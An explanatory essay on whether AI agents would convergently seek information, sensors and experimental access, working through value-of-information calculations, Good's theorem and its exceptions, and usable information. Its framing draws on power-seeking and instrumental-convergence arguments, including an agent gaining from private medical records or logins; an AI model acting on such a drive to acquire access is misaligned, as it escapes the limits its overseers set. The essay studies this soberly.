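# Information gathering, sensors and experimental access as convergent instrumental goals

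## The question and the terms it needs

Instrumental convergence is the hypothesis that capable agents with very different aims would pursue many of the same means, because some means, such as money, help with almost any aim. Most of the writing on it concerns artificial intelligence. These means include ways to find things out, such as sensors, data, laboratories and people who will answer questions. An agent that lacks a fact may need one of these more than it needs a faster processor.

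Suppose an agent has to open a safe with a four-digit code. In one version, the maker has published that the code is the four digits of π that begin at the ten-billionth decimal place. The agent knows this rule and how to calculate π, so the code follows from what it already knows, and it needs only a faster processor, or more time on a slow one, to work it out. In the other version, a machine at the factory drew the code at random and printed it on a card inside the casing. No amount of thinking would give the agent a reason to prefer one code to another, so somebody has to look at the card.

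In a *computation-limited problem*, such as the π safe, the answer follows from what the agent already knows, but the agent has not yet worked it out. In an *information-limited problem*, such as the card safe, better observations would improve the decision, but more thinking about the existing data would not. *Compute* means processing power and the time available for calculation.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) makes the same distinction using the example of a computer that runs a known program. Someone may be unsure of the program's output because they didn't see the coin toss that decided its input, or because they haven't had time to work out the result, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd. The paper calls the first kind of uncertainty empirical and the second logical. Thinking in isolation can resolve the uncertainty about the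 digit but not about the coin.

An observation can replace a calculation, though. If the π safe also had a card inside, the agent could open that safe by looking at the card instead of calculating the code. But the agent would still have to look at a card printed at random, because it can't calculate what the card says.

Most real problems mix the two, as Garrabrant and colleagues say of practical reasoning in general. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein likewise write in *New report* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that most practical reasoning involves some logical uncertainty. For example, a safe might come with a card bearing a long number, and its code might be the result of a slow calculation on that number. Working out the code would take both a view of the card and a fast processor. A chemist can be in much the same position if she has screening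 data that she has not analysed properly and a compound that only a trial can show to be safe. Which label fits a problem also depends on the agent and the time. Once the chemist has learned everything she can from her data, the rest of her problem is information-limited.

Evidence that extra thinking doesn't help is not enough to show that a problem is information-limited. One also has to supply the missing information and see the decision improve. In *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments*, Guruprasad, Rivera and colleagues (2026) put three AI models that read both images and text into mazes with keys, doors, switches and gates. The models couldn't know what a switch did until they flipped it. In 45 attempts at a set of trial mazes they reached the goal 27 times, and 30 times with extended thinking turned on. The small gain might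 suggest that the models lacked information, since thinking can't reveal what an untried switch does. But when the instructions explained every mechanism, the models succeeded 25 times, so ignorance of the mechanisms was probably not what held them back. When the researchers removed a written description of the current state, successes fell to 5, because the models failed to read the same facts from the image.

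### Agents, goals and convergence

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) describes artificial agents, very roughly, as AI systems that have goals in the external world and beliefs about it, and that do whatever they believe will best achieve those goals. A *utility function* assigns each possible outcome a number for how desirable the agent finds it. The *expected utility* of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability given that action. If an open safe is worth 1 and a closed one 0, a single random guess at the card safe has an expected utility of 0.0001.

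How far real systems will fit this description is open to dispute. Omohundro (2009) argued in *AGI-08 Talk* that an agent that does not maximise expected utility can be exploited. For example, an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will pay to travel in a circle. He thought advanced systems would remove such flaws from themselves. Tarsney is sceptical of arguments of this kind and treats expected utility maximisation as a substantive assumption. This assumption is still standard, and it does not limit what the agent wants.

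A *final goal* is something the agent values for its own sake, and the utility function represents it. An *instrumental goal* is something the agent pursues because it helps with something else. If opening the safe is a final goal, getting a torch to read the card by is an instrumental one. The usual definition of a *convergent instrumental goal* comes from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It is a goal that, if attained, would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations. Agents with different final goals therefore have reason to pursue it.

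The best-known lists of convergent instrumental goals do not give information its own category. Omohundro (2008) began with self-knowledge and self-improvement in *The Basic AI Drives*, and in his talk he also named preserving the utility function, self-protection and acquiring resources. Bostrom has five categories: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. He mentions information under cognitive enhancement, and Tarsney names it among the proposed candidates.

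The omission matters because Omohundro's talk lists resources as space, time, free energy and matter. An agent can build a telescope from matter and run it on energy, but a login to a hospital's patient records is none of these four resources, and neither is permission to run a clinical trial.

### Channels, actuators and experiments

An *observation channel* is any route by which the agent receives facts about the world, such as a camera, a database, a network connection or a locksmith who remembers the code. An *actuator* is anything the agent uses to change the world, including the conditions of an experiment. *Experimental access* is the ability to set conditions in the world and observe the result, directly or through others. An agent with no hands can have experimental access if a technician will run its experiments and report the results.

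Software agents can have very simple observation channels and actuators. *Thinking vs. Doing* (Shen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that carry out tasks on websites. Their observation channel provided the task, the current page's address, a structured outline of the page and a screenshot. Their actuators were six actions: click, type, scroll, go back, search, and stop with an answer. A click changes what the agent sees next, so it both acts on the site and produces a new observation. The maze models had a similar set of six actions, including toggle, which flips a switch. Flipping an unfamiliar switch and watching for a change is a very simple experiment.

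The card safe also allows an inefficient kind of experiment. An agent that can turn the dial but can't see the card can try codes one by one. Each failure rules out only one code, so the agent will need about 5,000 attempts on average. This method, sometimes called brute force, requires access to the dial, which computing power can't replace. A faster processor wouldn't allow a fourth attempt if the safe locked permanently after three wrong codes.

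### Measuring uncertainty in bits

An agent that observes something should change its beliefs by the right amount, and Bayes' theorem gives that amount:

P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

Here h is a hypothesis, e is the evidence, and P(h | e) is the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. Suppose a fair coin lies under a cup, and a sensor correctly reports which side is up nine times in ten. The probability that it reports heads is 0.9 if the coin shows heads and 0.1 if it shows tails, which makes 0.5 overall. If the sensor reports heads, the probability of heads rises from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.9.

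*Entropy* measures how uncertain the agent is over a whole set of possibilities. For possibilities with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of exactly 1 bit. A biased coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, since anyone who bets on heads will usually be right. A coin with two heads has none. The card safe, with 10,000 equally likely codes, has log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits.

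*Mutual information* is the average amount by which learning one quantity reduces the entropy of another. A clear view of the fair coin carries 1 bit about it. A clear view of the biased coin carries 0.47 bits, which is all of the uncertainty about that coin. The cheap sensor leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the fair coin whichever way it reads, so it carries 0.53 bits. It carries only 0.21 bits about the biased coin. The *information gain* of an observation the agent has not yet made is the expected reduction in uncertainty from making it. For the safe, looking at the card has an information gain of 13.3 bits, and a first attempt at the dial has a gain of about 0.0015 bits.

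The definition uses an average because a single observation can leave the agent less certain. If the sensor reports tails for the biased coin, the probability of heads drops from 0.9 to 0.5 and the entropy rises from 0.47 bits to 1, even though the agent has learned something. But 82% of reports are heads, and these raise the probability of heads to nearly 0.99, so the agent can still expect to end up less uncertain.

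The π safe fits badly into this scheme. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that under the laws of probability, a perfect reasoner must be at least as sure of any true statement about the digits of π as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. By that standard, the π code has zero entropy even before anyone calculates it, so bits in the usual sense measure only what an agent can learn only by observation. An agent with a finite processor still doesn't know the code before calculating it, and ordinary probability theory can't represent that kind of ignorance. Garrabrant and colleagues offer an algorithm that assigns sensible probabilities to uncalculated facts, but they grant that it is impractical.

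They also don't measure whether the information is useful to the agent. The serial numbers of a million banknotes contain many bits, but they don't help an agent that needs to open a safe.

### Useful, worth the cost, and sought

Arguments about information as a convergent goal often conflate three claims: that information would be useful, that its value outweighs the downsides of getting it, and that the agent will seek it.

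Usefulness is the weakest of them. It requires only that an agent could expect to decide better with the information than without it. The *value of information* is the expected utility of deciding with an observation minus the expected utility of deciding without it. An observation is worth making only if this value exceeds what the agent must give up to make it. If the card safe holds $50 and a locksmith charges $80 to open the casing, the code is useful but not worth getting. Bostrom allows that an agent may prefer less knowledge when acquiring it takes a lot of resources.

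The claim that agents will seek information needs separate support from the claim that information would help them. Bostrom's statement of the convergence thesis moves straight from what would help agents to what many intelligent agents are likely to pursue. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates the claim about what would help, which he calls "Goal Realization", from the claim about what agents will do, which he calls "Goal Pursuit". He argues that the second is much harder to establish because agents have more than one goal. Money would help with many of his own aims, he writes, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it. His argument is about power, but it also applies to data. An agent might gain a good deal from reading private medical records and still leave them unread because it values privacy.

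Agents can also fail to seek information for more ordinary reasons. In the main test by Guruprasad and colleagues, 105 attempts took place in mazes with a switch and a gate. In 38 of them, a model stood on a working switch, where one action would have opened the gate and shown what the switch was for. Across all 105 attempts, the models flipped a switch twice and never reached the goal. They may not have recognised the switch, because the main test used images without text, the condition under which the same models had done worst in the trials, so the result doesn't establish a lack of curiosity. Either way, knowing that an observation was worth making was not enough to predict that these models would make it.

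The reverse also happens. In *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined records of AI agents at work and found that they repeated lookups whose results they already had, such as rereading an unchanged file. The second reading provides no information gain as long as the earlier result is still in the agent's context. An agent can therefore have a habit of looking things up that depends little on how useful the lookups are.

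### The next unit of effort

Almost all agents can decide repeatedly whether to spend their next portion of time, money or processing power on thinking or on gathering information. Additional thinking eventually stops helping. Zeng and colleagues varied how much reasoning one model, Kimi-K3, did on a fixed set of tasks, and measured the reasoning in tokens, the fragments of text that a model produces. Going from low to high effort used 0.99 million more tokens and raised the success rate from 69.7% to 78.4%. Going from high to maximum used another 0.80 million and brought no measurable improvement. They did not test whether better access to information would have solved the remaining tasks, so the result shows that extra reasoning stopped helping this model but does not establish why.

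Shen and colleagues came closer to a direct comparison. They ran a small model, Gemma 3 12B, on 62 website tasks, and whenever it declared a task finished, they prompted it to think again and gave it the option to keep acting. Success rose from 23% to at least 28%. When they used a similar amount of compute on longer reasoning before each action, or on sampling several candidate actions and taking a vote, the gain was under 3%. They attribute the difference to new information, because longer thinking only reorganises what the agent already has. That is plausible, but five percentage points on 62 tasks is about three tasks. Some of the gain also came from the agent rechecking its work. In one example, it notices that it had only found an address on the page when the task was to change it, which required no new information.

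This kind of comparison can go either way, depending on the task, how hard access is to get, and how much the agent has already learned from its data. The answer is obvious for the two safes, but not for an agent that wants to cure a disease or make a profit. When would such an agent put its next unit of effort into access to the world instead of more compute?

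## Why information helps with almost any goal, and the exceptions

An agent can choose sensibly between access and compute only if it has some idea of what an observation is worth. In simple cases it can calculate this. Suppose a mining company believes there is a 0.4 probability of ore under a site. Digging is worth 100 units of utility if there is ore and −50 if there isn't. Walking away is worth 0.

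With no more information, digging has an expected utility of 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 50 = 10, so the company should dig. If it could first find out for certain whether there was ore, it would dig only when there was, and its expected utility would be 0.4 × 100 = 40. Perfect information is therefore worth 40 − 10 = 30.

Real surveys make mistakes. Suppose a survey gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not there is ore. There are four possible cases:

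| Case | Probability | Utility of digging | Probability × utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ore, and the survey reports ore | 0.32 | 100 | 32 |
| No ore, but the survey reports ore | 0.12 | −50 | −6 |
| Ore, but the survey reports none | 0.08 | 100 | 8 |
| No ore, and the survey reports none | 0.48 | −50 | −24 |

If the survey reports ore, the company should dig, because the two cases with that report contribute 32 − 6 = 26 to its expected utility. If the survey reports none, digging would contribute 8 − 24 = −16, so the company should not dig, which contributes 0. The survey raises expected utility from 10 to 26, so it is worth 16.

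Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, sets out the standard calculation, which in simplified notation is:

value of information = Σₑ P(e) maxₐ EU(a | e) − maxₐ EU(a)

Here a is an act, e is a possible result of the observation, and EU(a | e) is the expected utility of the act given that result. The agent picks the best act after seeing the result in the first term, and before seeing it in the second.

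### Good's theorem

A free observation never lowers the expected utility of an agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' theorem and then picks the best act. This result is usually named after I. J. Good, who published a short proof in 1967. Pettigrew (2024) points out in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* that Janina Hosiasson had already proved it in 1931. Skyrms describes in *The Value of Knowledge* two manuscript pages from the 1920s on which Frank Ramsey sketched a version.

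The proof depends on the fact that an agent can ignore what it learns:

1. Take any act and split its expected utility according to what the observation might show. The parts add up to the original figure. For digging, the parts are 26 and −16, which add up to 10.
2. After each possible result, the agent can still do whatever it would have done without looking. The best act open to it is therefore at least as good as that one, given the result.
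3. Since this holds after every result, it also holds on average:

Σₑ P(e) maxₐ EU(a | e) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ P(e) EU(a | e)

The left side is the expected utility of looking first, and the right side is the expected utility of deciding now. They are equal if the same act is best whatever the observation shows. Looking is strictly better if there is some chance that, given the result, another act would have higher expected utility than the one the agent would have chosen without looking.

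The theorem concerns what the agent can expect, so looking can still turn out badly. Pettigrew gives an example in which someone learns something true and makes a worse choice because of it. The mining company runs a similar risk, with an 8% chance that the survey misses the ore and the company forgoes a gain of 100. But there is a 48% chance that the survey correctly reports no ore and saves the company from losing 50. The expected net benefit is 0.48 × 50 − 0.08 × 100, which is 16 again.

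Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the result to uncertain evidence, such as a glimpse in poor light that makes one colour more likely but not certain. Pettigrew shows that the result holds even if the agent doesn't yet know which decision it will face, provided that it also updates when it finds out which one. This matters because agents often collect data long before they know what they will use it for.

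### How the value depends on the goal

Two other agents have the same beliefs and the same survey. A speculator can bet against the mine. The bet is worth −50 if there is ore and 100 if there isn't. A contractor can dig for a fixed fee worth 10, whether or not there is ore. Each gets 0 for doing nothing.

| Agent | Expected utility with no survey | Perfect information adds | The 80% survey adds | A survey has value if its accuracy exceeds |
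|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mining company | 10 | 30 | 16 | 57% |
| Speculator | 40 | 20 | 4 | 75% |
| Contractor | 10 | 0 | 0 | no level |

The survey has the same information gain for all three, about 0.27 bits, but it is worth four times as much to the company as to the speculator. The company should dig as long as the probability of ore is above 1/3. That probability starts at 0.4, so modestly bad news is enough to change the company's decision. The speculator should bet unless the probability of ore is above 2/3, and a report of ore raises it to 0.73, just enough to change the speculator's decision. No report could change the contractor's choice.

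Many goals therefore give an agent a reason to gather information, but the strength of that reason varies, and some goals give none. To get a rough idea of how often there is no reason, suppose that a computer draws each agent's two payoffs for acting, one for each state, from the same bell curve centred on zero. (Tarsney also uses random utility functions to represent ignorance of an agent's final goals.) Half of these agents would gain nothing from perfect information, because acting would be right in both states or wrong in both. The 80% survey would help only about a third of all the agents.

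When only one choice depends on a fact, then, the fact is useless for many goals. But most agents make more than one choice. If an agent faces ten choices that depend on the same fact, each with payoffs drawn in this way, the chance that perfect information would improve none of them is 1 in 1,024. The claim that information helps with almost any goal is therefore much more plausible for an agent with a long and varied future than for one with a single narrow task.

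Two pieces of weak evidence can be valuable together even if neither is valuable alone. A survey that was right 55% of the time would be worth nothing to the mining company, even though it carries some information. A report of no ore would lower the probability of ore from 0.4 to 0.35, which is still above 1/3, so the company would dig anyway. But if two such surveys with unrelated errors both reported no ore, the probability would drop to 0.31 and the company would not dig. The pair is therefore worth about 1 unit.

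Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed more generally in 1984 that, under certain conditions, the first small amount of information has no marginal value. The benefit can then grow faster as the agent acquires more. An agent that judged each weak sensor separately might reject all of them, even if the whole set was well worth having.

### When every agent prefers the same experiment

In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell showed that experiment A is at least as good as experiment B for every decision-maker, whatever their beliefs and goals, exactly when B is a *garbled* version of A. This means that someone could reproduce B's results by adding random noise to A's. The noise must not depend on the state of the world, or it would carry information itself.

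In *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, Ye argues that evidence gives every agent a larger set of plans that it can carry out. Ye illustrates this with two weather forecasts, one right 90% of the time and the other 80%. Anyone who has the 90% forecast can reverse it at random one time in eight, and the result will be right 0.9 × 7/8 + 0.1 × 1/8 = 80% of the time. They can therefore follow any plan that the 80% forecast allows, as well as some that it doesn't, such as taking an umbrella on 90% of rainy days and only 10% of dry ones.

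Giving an agent an additional sensor is always an improvement in Blackwell's sense, because the agent can ignore the new readings and do as well as before. If the sensor is free, agents with any goals can all accept it. But they may disagree over which of two sensors to have, because often neither is a garbled version of the other.

Suppose the mining company and the speculator can each have one of two surveys. A sensitive survey never misses ore, but it also reports ore at half of the barren sites. A cautious survey never reports ore at a barren site, but it misses half of the sites that have ore. The sensitive survey is worth 15 to the company and nothing to the speculator, while the cautious one is worth 10 to each. The company should therefore choose the sensitive survey, even though the cautious one has the higher information gain (0.32 bits against 0.28). Choosing experiments by information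 gain can give a different answer from choosing by expected utility.

### Which observations can have value

An agent's designer may know which variables influence which others but may not know the probabilities and payoffs. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give a test for this situation that uses only a diagram. Each variable is a point, and arrows show which variables influence which others. One point is the agent's decision, and at least one is its utility. An arrow from a variable to the decision means that the agent observes that variable before choosing.

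One tests a variable by adding an arrow from it to the decision, then looking for an open path, along arrows in either direction, from the variable to any utility that the decision affects. An observation that the agent already has blocks a path if it lies between a cause and its effect, or if it is a common cause of the variables on either side. The decision itself can block a path in the same way. A path that runs through a common effect of two variables is open only if the agent observes that effect or something it influences, directly or indirectly.

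If every path is blocked, the variable has no value to the agent. If a path is open, the variable has value under some probabilities and payoffs that fit the diagram. Everitt and colleagues proved that, for agents that make a single decision, no test based on the diagram alone could rule out more variables. The test applies only to variables that the decision doesn't influence.

Their example is a university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades. They assume that an applicant's race affects which school they attended, that the school affects their education and so their grades, and that gender has no effect. The test shows that knowing the school can help the model, but knowing gender can't. By the same reasoning, knowing race could help only a model that didn't know the school.

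The rule about common effects gives agents a reason to learn about their own instruments. A thermometer's error is unrelated to the room's temperature, but both affect the reading. Once an agent has seen the reading, it can use knowledge of the error to work out the temperature.

The test does not show how much an observation is worth. The mining company and the speculator have the same diagram, in which ore affects utility, yet the survey is worth 16 to one of them and 4 to the other. The contractor's diagram has no arrow from ore to utility, so the test correctly gives the survey no value.

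### Costs and side effects

Gathering information can be a mistake even for an ordinary expected utility maximiser if it uses too many resources or if other people react to it in ways that hurt the agent's goals. The more unusual exceptions to Good's theorem arise only if the agent follows a different decision theory, has imprecise beliefs, or can't properly identify the evidence it receives.

The simplest exception, and probably the most common, is when information isn't free. The mining company should pay up to 16 for the 80% survey, the speculator up to 4 and the contractor nothing. Gathering information also takes time the agent could have spent on something else, such as making a sandwich, in Pettigrew's example. These cases don't contradict the theorem, which is about free observations.

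Even free information can harm an agent's goals if the agent never stops collecting it. Skyrms imagines an agent that can always put off its decision to make another free observation. If it does so every time, it never acts. It has to evaluate the whole policy of waiting, including the chance that it never decides.

An observation may also change the thing observed. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment. He is sure it is dry because he lit it earlier to check. Good's proof assumes that the experiment does not change the state of the world and that the agent will still have the same acts available afterwards. Lighting the match violates both assumptions.

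The agent must also expect to handle the information well. In Skyrms's account, an agent that trusts a learning process should give a claim a probability of 0.1 now, on the supposition that it will later give the claim that probability. Ulysses, for example, doesn't trust the effect of the sirens' song on his beliefs. He expects the song to convince him that the rocks are safe, but he doesn't regard his future opinion as evidence about the rocks. He is therefore right to arrange not to hear the song, even though listening takes no effort or resources.

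### Being seen to know

Other people may act differently if they find out that an agent has gathered information. As *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes, Skyrms showed in 1984 that the guarantee that information helps can fail in strategic situations, where an agent's actions change the probabilities of the states it cares about.

For example, suppose two farmers know a river will flood one of their fields, and each field is equally likely to be the one. The dry field will yield 100 sacks of grain and the flooded one none. Each farmer's utility is the square root of the number of sacks they end up with, so they dislike risk. If they agree to share the harvest equally, each gets 50 sacks and a utility of about 7.1. If they don't, each has an even chance of a utility of 10 or 0, so their expected utility is 5.

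Public information can destroy the opportunity to insure against a risk, as the economist Jack Hirshleifer described in 1971. Suppose two farmers plan to sign an agreement to insure each other against a flood that will hit one of their fields. If a forecaster announces which field will flood before they sign, the farmer with the safe field will refuse. Before the announcement, both farmers should therefore hope that it doesn't come, even though it is free and accurate.

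If a farmer secretly read the forecast, she would sign only if her own field was going to flood, and her expected utility would be about 8.5. But if her neighbour knew she had read it, he would take her willingness to sign as proof that his field was safe, and he would refuse. Her expected utility would then return to 5, even if she never revealed the forecast. The harm comes from her neighbour knowing that she looked, so Good's theorem applies again if she can look in secret.

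Ignorance can also serve as a commitment. A blackmailer has little reason to send threats to someone who never opens letters, so that person may be better off leaving their post unread, as long as the blackmailer knows about the habit.

### Agents that weigh risk differently

Good's theorem is a result about expected utility, but some philosophers think a rational agent may give more weight to the worst outcomes than expected utility allows. Buchak (2010), in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering*, argues that such an agent can rationally decide without looking for more evidence.

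Her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, values a gamble by starting with its worst outcome. It then adds each possible improvement multiplied by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. A cautious agent might square the probability. If the mining company did this, digging without a survey would be worth −50 + 0.4² × 150 = −26, so it would decline to dig and get 0.

Now suppose the company can have the 80% survey for free. If the survey indicated ore, the probability of ore would rise to 0.73 and digging would be worth about 29, so the company would dig. Before the survey, the company can foresee that accepting it would mean a 12% chance of digging for nothing, a 56% chance of not digging, and a 32% chance of finding ore. The risk-weighted value of accepting is therefore −50 + 0.88² × 50 + 0.32² × 100 = −1.04, which is worse than 0, so the company should refuse the survey.

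Buchak attributes such cases to the risk of misleading evidence, which the chance of good evidence doesn't always offset. Here that risk is the 12% chance of a false report of ore. A more accurate survey would reduce it, and the company would accept a free one that was right 90% of the time. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2020) argue in *Avoiding risk and avoiding evidence* that if this kind of caution is rational, avoiding evidence can sometimes be commendable from the standpoint of forming accurate beliefs, as well as practically useful.

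According to Ye, some writers treat the refusal of free evidence as a serious drawback of such theories. Ye replies that the problem comes from the agent's later choice, not from the evidence. The company could get the survey and still walk away whatever the results, which would leave it no worse off. Ye calls an agent *resolute* if it sticks to the plan that looked best beforehand, and argues that more informative evidence is never worse for an agent that is certain it will be resolute.

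Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent should be resolute. A resolute company would stick to its earlier plan and walk away from a site after a report of ore, even though it now wants to dig there. Others think the company should make each decision afresh and plan around the choices it expects to make later. Ye doesn't settle the dispute, and an agent that can bind itself in advance doesn't need to settle it.

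### Imprecise probabilities

An agent with no good grounds for any single probability distribution can keep a set of distributions that are all compatible with its evidence. A common cautious rule, Γ-maximin, is to choose the act with the highest worst-case expected utility across the set.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2014) describes an example in which somebody tosses a fair coin twice, but the second toss may depend on the first in any way. Suppose an agent can bet on heads on the second toss, winning 3 if it is right and losing 2 if it is wrong. Before seeing either toss, it gives heads a probability of 0.5, so the bet is worth 0.5 and it accepts. After it sees the first toss, the probability of heads on the second could be anything from 0 to 1. In the worst case the bet is worth −2, so it declines.

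This happens whether the first toss shows heads or tails. The agent therefore knows in advance that if it looks at the first toss, it will miss out on a bet worth 0.5. Statisticians call this widening of the possible probabilities *dilation*. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld argued in 2008 that free evidence can be unwelcome to agents with imprecise probabilities.

The loss can be large. In a similar case in *When Ignorance is Bliss* (2014), an agent has to guess whether an event will happen. It knows the event's probability, but not how the event depends on something else it can observe. If the probability is 0.99, an agent that ignores the observation can guess correctly 99% of the time, while one that uses it and then guards against the worst case will guess at random and be right only half the time.

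*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* explains the conflict by imagining an opponent who picks the worst distribution for the agent. If the opponent must pick before the agent makes its observation, the agent's best plan may be to ignore the observation, but if the opponent can pick afterwards, the agent should use it. The agent has to decide which opponent it is guarding against, and switching partway through causes problems.

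This suggests a reply like Ye's. Iskandar defines the value of information for a cautious agent by letting it choose a complete policy in advance, such as "bet if the first toss is heads, otherwise decline". The agent can choose a policy that ignores the observation, so the value can't be negative. For the coin, always betting is still worth 0.5. Another possible reply is to update differently. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) shows that the same set of beliefs can dilate under one updating rule and not under another.

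### When looking is bad news

*Causal decision theory* ranks an act by what it would bring about, while *evidential decision theory* ranks it by how well things are likely to go given that the agent performs it. The two usually agree, but Skyrms uses a variation on Newcomb's problem to show that Good's theorem fails for the evidential theory.

An agent can take only an opaque box, or take both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Suppose she is right 90% of the time. An evidential agent will take only the opaque box, because doing so is strong evidence that it contains the $1,000,000. The agent's expected winnings are $900,000.

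Suppose the predictor offers the agent a free look inside the opaque box, and that she is just as accurate about people who look. After looking, the agent will take both boxes, since this gives it $1,000 more whatever it saw. But when people take both boxes, the predictor has usually expected it and left the opaque box empty. The agent therefore expects 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000 if it looks. It will refuse the look, and would even pay a large sum to avoid it.

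A causal agent reasons that the contents are already fixed and that it will take both boxes whatever it sees, so looking gains it nothing but does no harm. Skyrms argues that Good's theorem holds for causal decision theory whenever the observation is free and only gives information about the state of the world. According to Pettigrew, Michael Nielsen proved a stronger result in 2024. Nielsen found that, within a broad family of decision theories that includes the evidential theory, the guarantee holds only for a particular group of causal theories.

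This does not clearly count against the evidential theory, because in Skyrms's set-up evidential agents who refuse to look tend to leave with far more money than those who look. The case also depends on a predictor who can foresee the choices of people who look, and few ordinary observations involve one.

### Evidence that the agent can't identify

Good's proof assumes that the possible results of an observation form a *partition*, meaning that exactly one of them is true in each state of the world. Ye describes a case, which Arif Ahmed and Bernhard Salow used in 2019, where this assumption fails.

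A clock has one hand and no markings. The hand points in one of four equally likely directions, numbered 1 to 4 around the face. An agent looking from a distance can rule out only the direction opposite the hand. If the hand points to 1, the agent learns that it points to 1, 2 or 4. The agent may bet that the number is odd or that it is even, gaining 0.4 if right and losing 0.6 if wrong.

Without looking, the agent would lose 0.1 on average from either bet, so it declines both. If it looks when the hand points to 1, two of the three remaining possibilities are even, so it bets on even and loses. The same happens wherever the hand points, so an agent that looks always loses 0.6.

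If this agent could tell which three numbers its evidence left open, it would know that the hand pointed to the middle one. So the example works only if an agent can have evidence without being able to tell exactly what that evidence is. Some philosophers accept that this is possible, including Timothy Williamson, who devised the clock example.

An agent that knows about a flaw in its evidence can plan around it, so even a reliably misleading sensor can be very useful to an agent that knows how it misleads. Ye considers an agent that identifies its evidence correctly 80% of the time. If it bets as the evidence seems to suggest, it loses 0.4 on average. If it plans in advance to bet the opposite way, it gains 0.2 on average.

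Not every failure to form a partition causes harm. As Pettigrew explains, John Geanakoplos proved in 1989 that free evidence is still safe under three weaker conditions: what the agent learns is true, the agent also learns that it has learned it, and whenever two possible pieces of evidence overlap, one implies the other. Suppose a watchman has a perfect fire alarm but never notices when it is silent. If it rings, he learns that there is a fire, and if it doesn't, he learns nothing. His evidence doesn't form a partition, because "there is a fire" overlaps with knowing nothing either way. But it meets all three conditions, so he can't expect to do worse by having the alarm.

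## What more computation can and cannot replace

An agent has no reason to spend resources on a new observation if it could get the same answer by thinking harder about data it already has. Whether more thinking is enough depends on what information the data contain and how much of it the agent has already extracted.

A theorem called the *data processing inequality* sets the upper limit. Let W be the quantity the agent wants to know, X its data, and Y the result of any calculation on X. Then

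I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; X)

where I is mutual information. No calculation on a dataset, however long, adds information about the quantity that produced it. The proof is short:

1. Y depends on W only through X, so someone who already has X learns nothing more about W from Y. X and Y together carry exactly as much information about W as X alone.
2. X and Y together carry at least as much information about W as Y alone.
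3. Y alone therefore carries no more than X alone.

For example, one reading from the sensor that is right nine times in ten carries 0.53 bits about the fair coin, and a year of analysis would not increase that. A second reading with an independent error would bring the total to 0.74 bits.

In Blackwell's terms, the result of a calculation on raw data is a garbled version of that data. An agent with unlimited processing power would never do better with the result than with the raw data, whatever its goals.

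X has to include everything the agent brings to the calculation. If a program contains a table of melting points, the table is part of the data. Calculations often seem to produce new facts about the world because somebody measured those facts earlier and built them into the program.

### What a limited agent can still extract

Every real agent has limited computing power, and the inequality can be a poor guide to what such an agent should do. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages carry a lot of information about the opponent's plans, because an agent with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. Any other agent can predict the plans much more easily from the decrypted text.

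To capture this difference, they define information relative to a set V of prediction rules that the agent is able to use. Each rule takes the data and gives a probability for every possible value of W. Let H_V(W | X) be the average of −log₂ of the probability given to the true value, under the best rule in V. Let H_V(W) be the same quantity for an agent without the data. Then

usable information = H_V(W) − H_V(W | X)

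If V contains every possible rule, this is ordinary mutual information.

Suppose the safe's code is the result of a slow calculation on a random number printed on a card. The card carries all 13.3 bits of information about the code, but the usable information is zero for an agent whose processor is too slow to do better than guess. If somebody else does the calculation and writes the answer on the card, the usable information rises to 13.3 bits, although the mutual information hasn't changed.

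An agent can be limited by the kind of rule it uses, not just by its speed. *Linear* rules, for instance, weigh each input separately and add up the results. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that data can carry a lot of information about something but very little that a linear rule can use. If a lamp is on when exactly one of two switches is up, the two switches together determine whether the lamp is on, but neither gives any clue alone. A linear rule can therefore do no better than chance until someone calculates whether the switches differ.

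Xu and colleagues prove that adding rules to V never increases the agent's remaining uncertainty. They also prove that if X is independent of W, the usable information is zero for every V, so no processor helps with a code printed at random inside the casing. It follows that one can split the agent's remaining uncertainty into two parts:

H_V(W | X) = H(W | X) + [H_V(W | X) − H(W | X)]

The first part would remain after unlimited thinking, so the agent needs new observations to reduce it. Better thinking could remove the part in brackets. An agent usually can't tell how large each part is, because it would have to know what unlimited thinking would find.

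Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, ask how much of a dataset an observer with limited time could learn to predict. They consider every program that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit T. Each program has a total cost in bits: its own length |P|, plus the average number of bits it takes to record the data with the program's help. If P* is the program with the lowest total cost, then

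epiplexity = |P*|

time-bounded entropy = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

*Epiplexity* measures the structure that the observer can find. *Time-bounded entropy* measures what still looks random to it.

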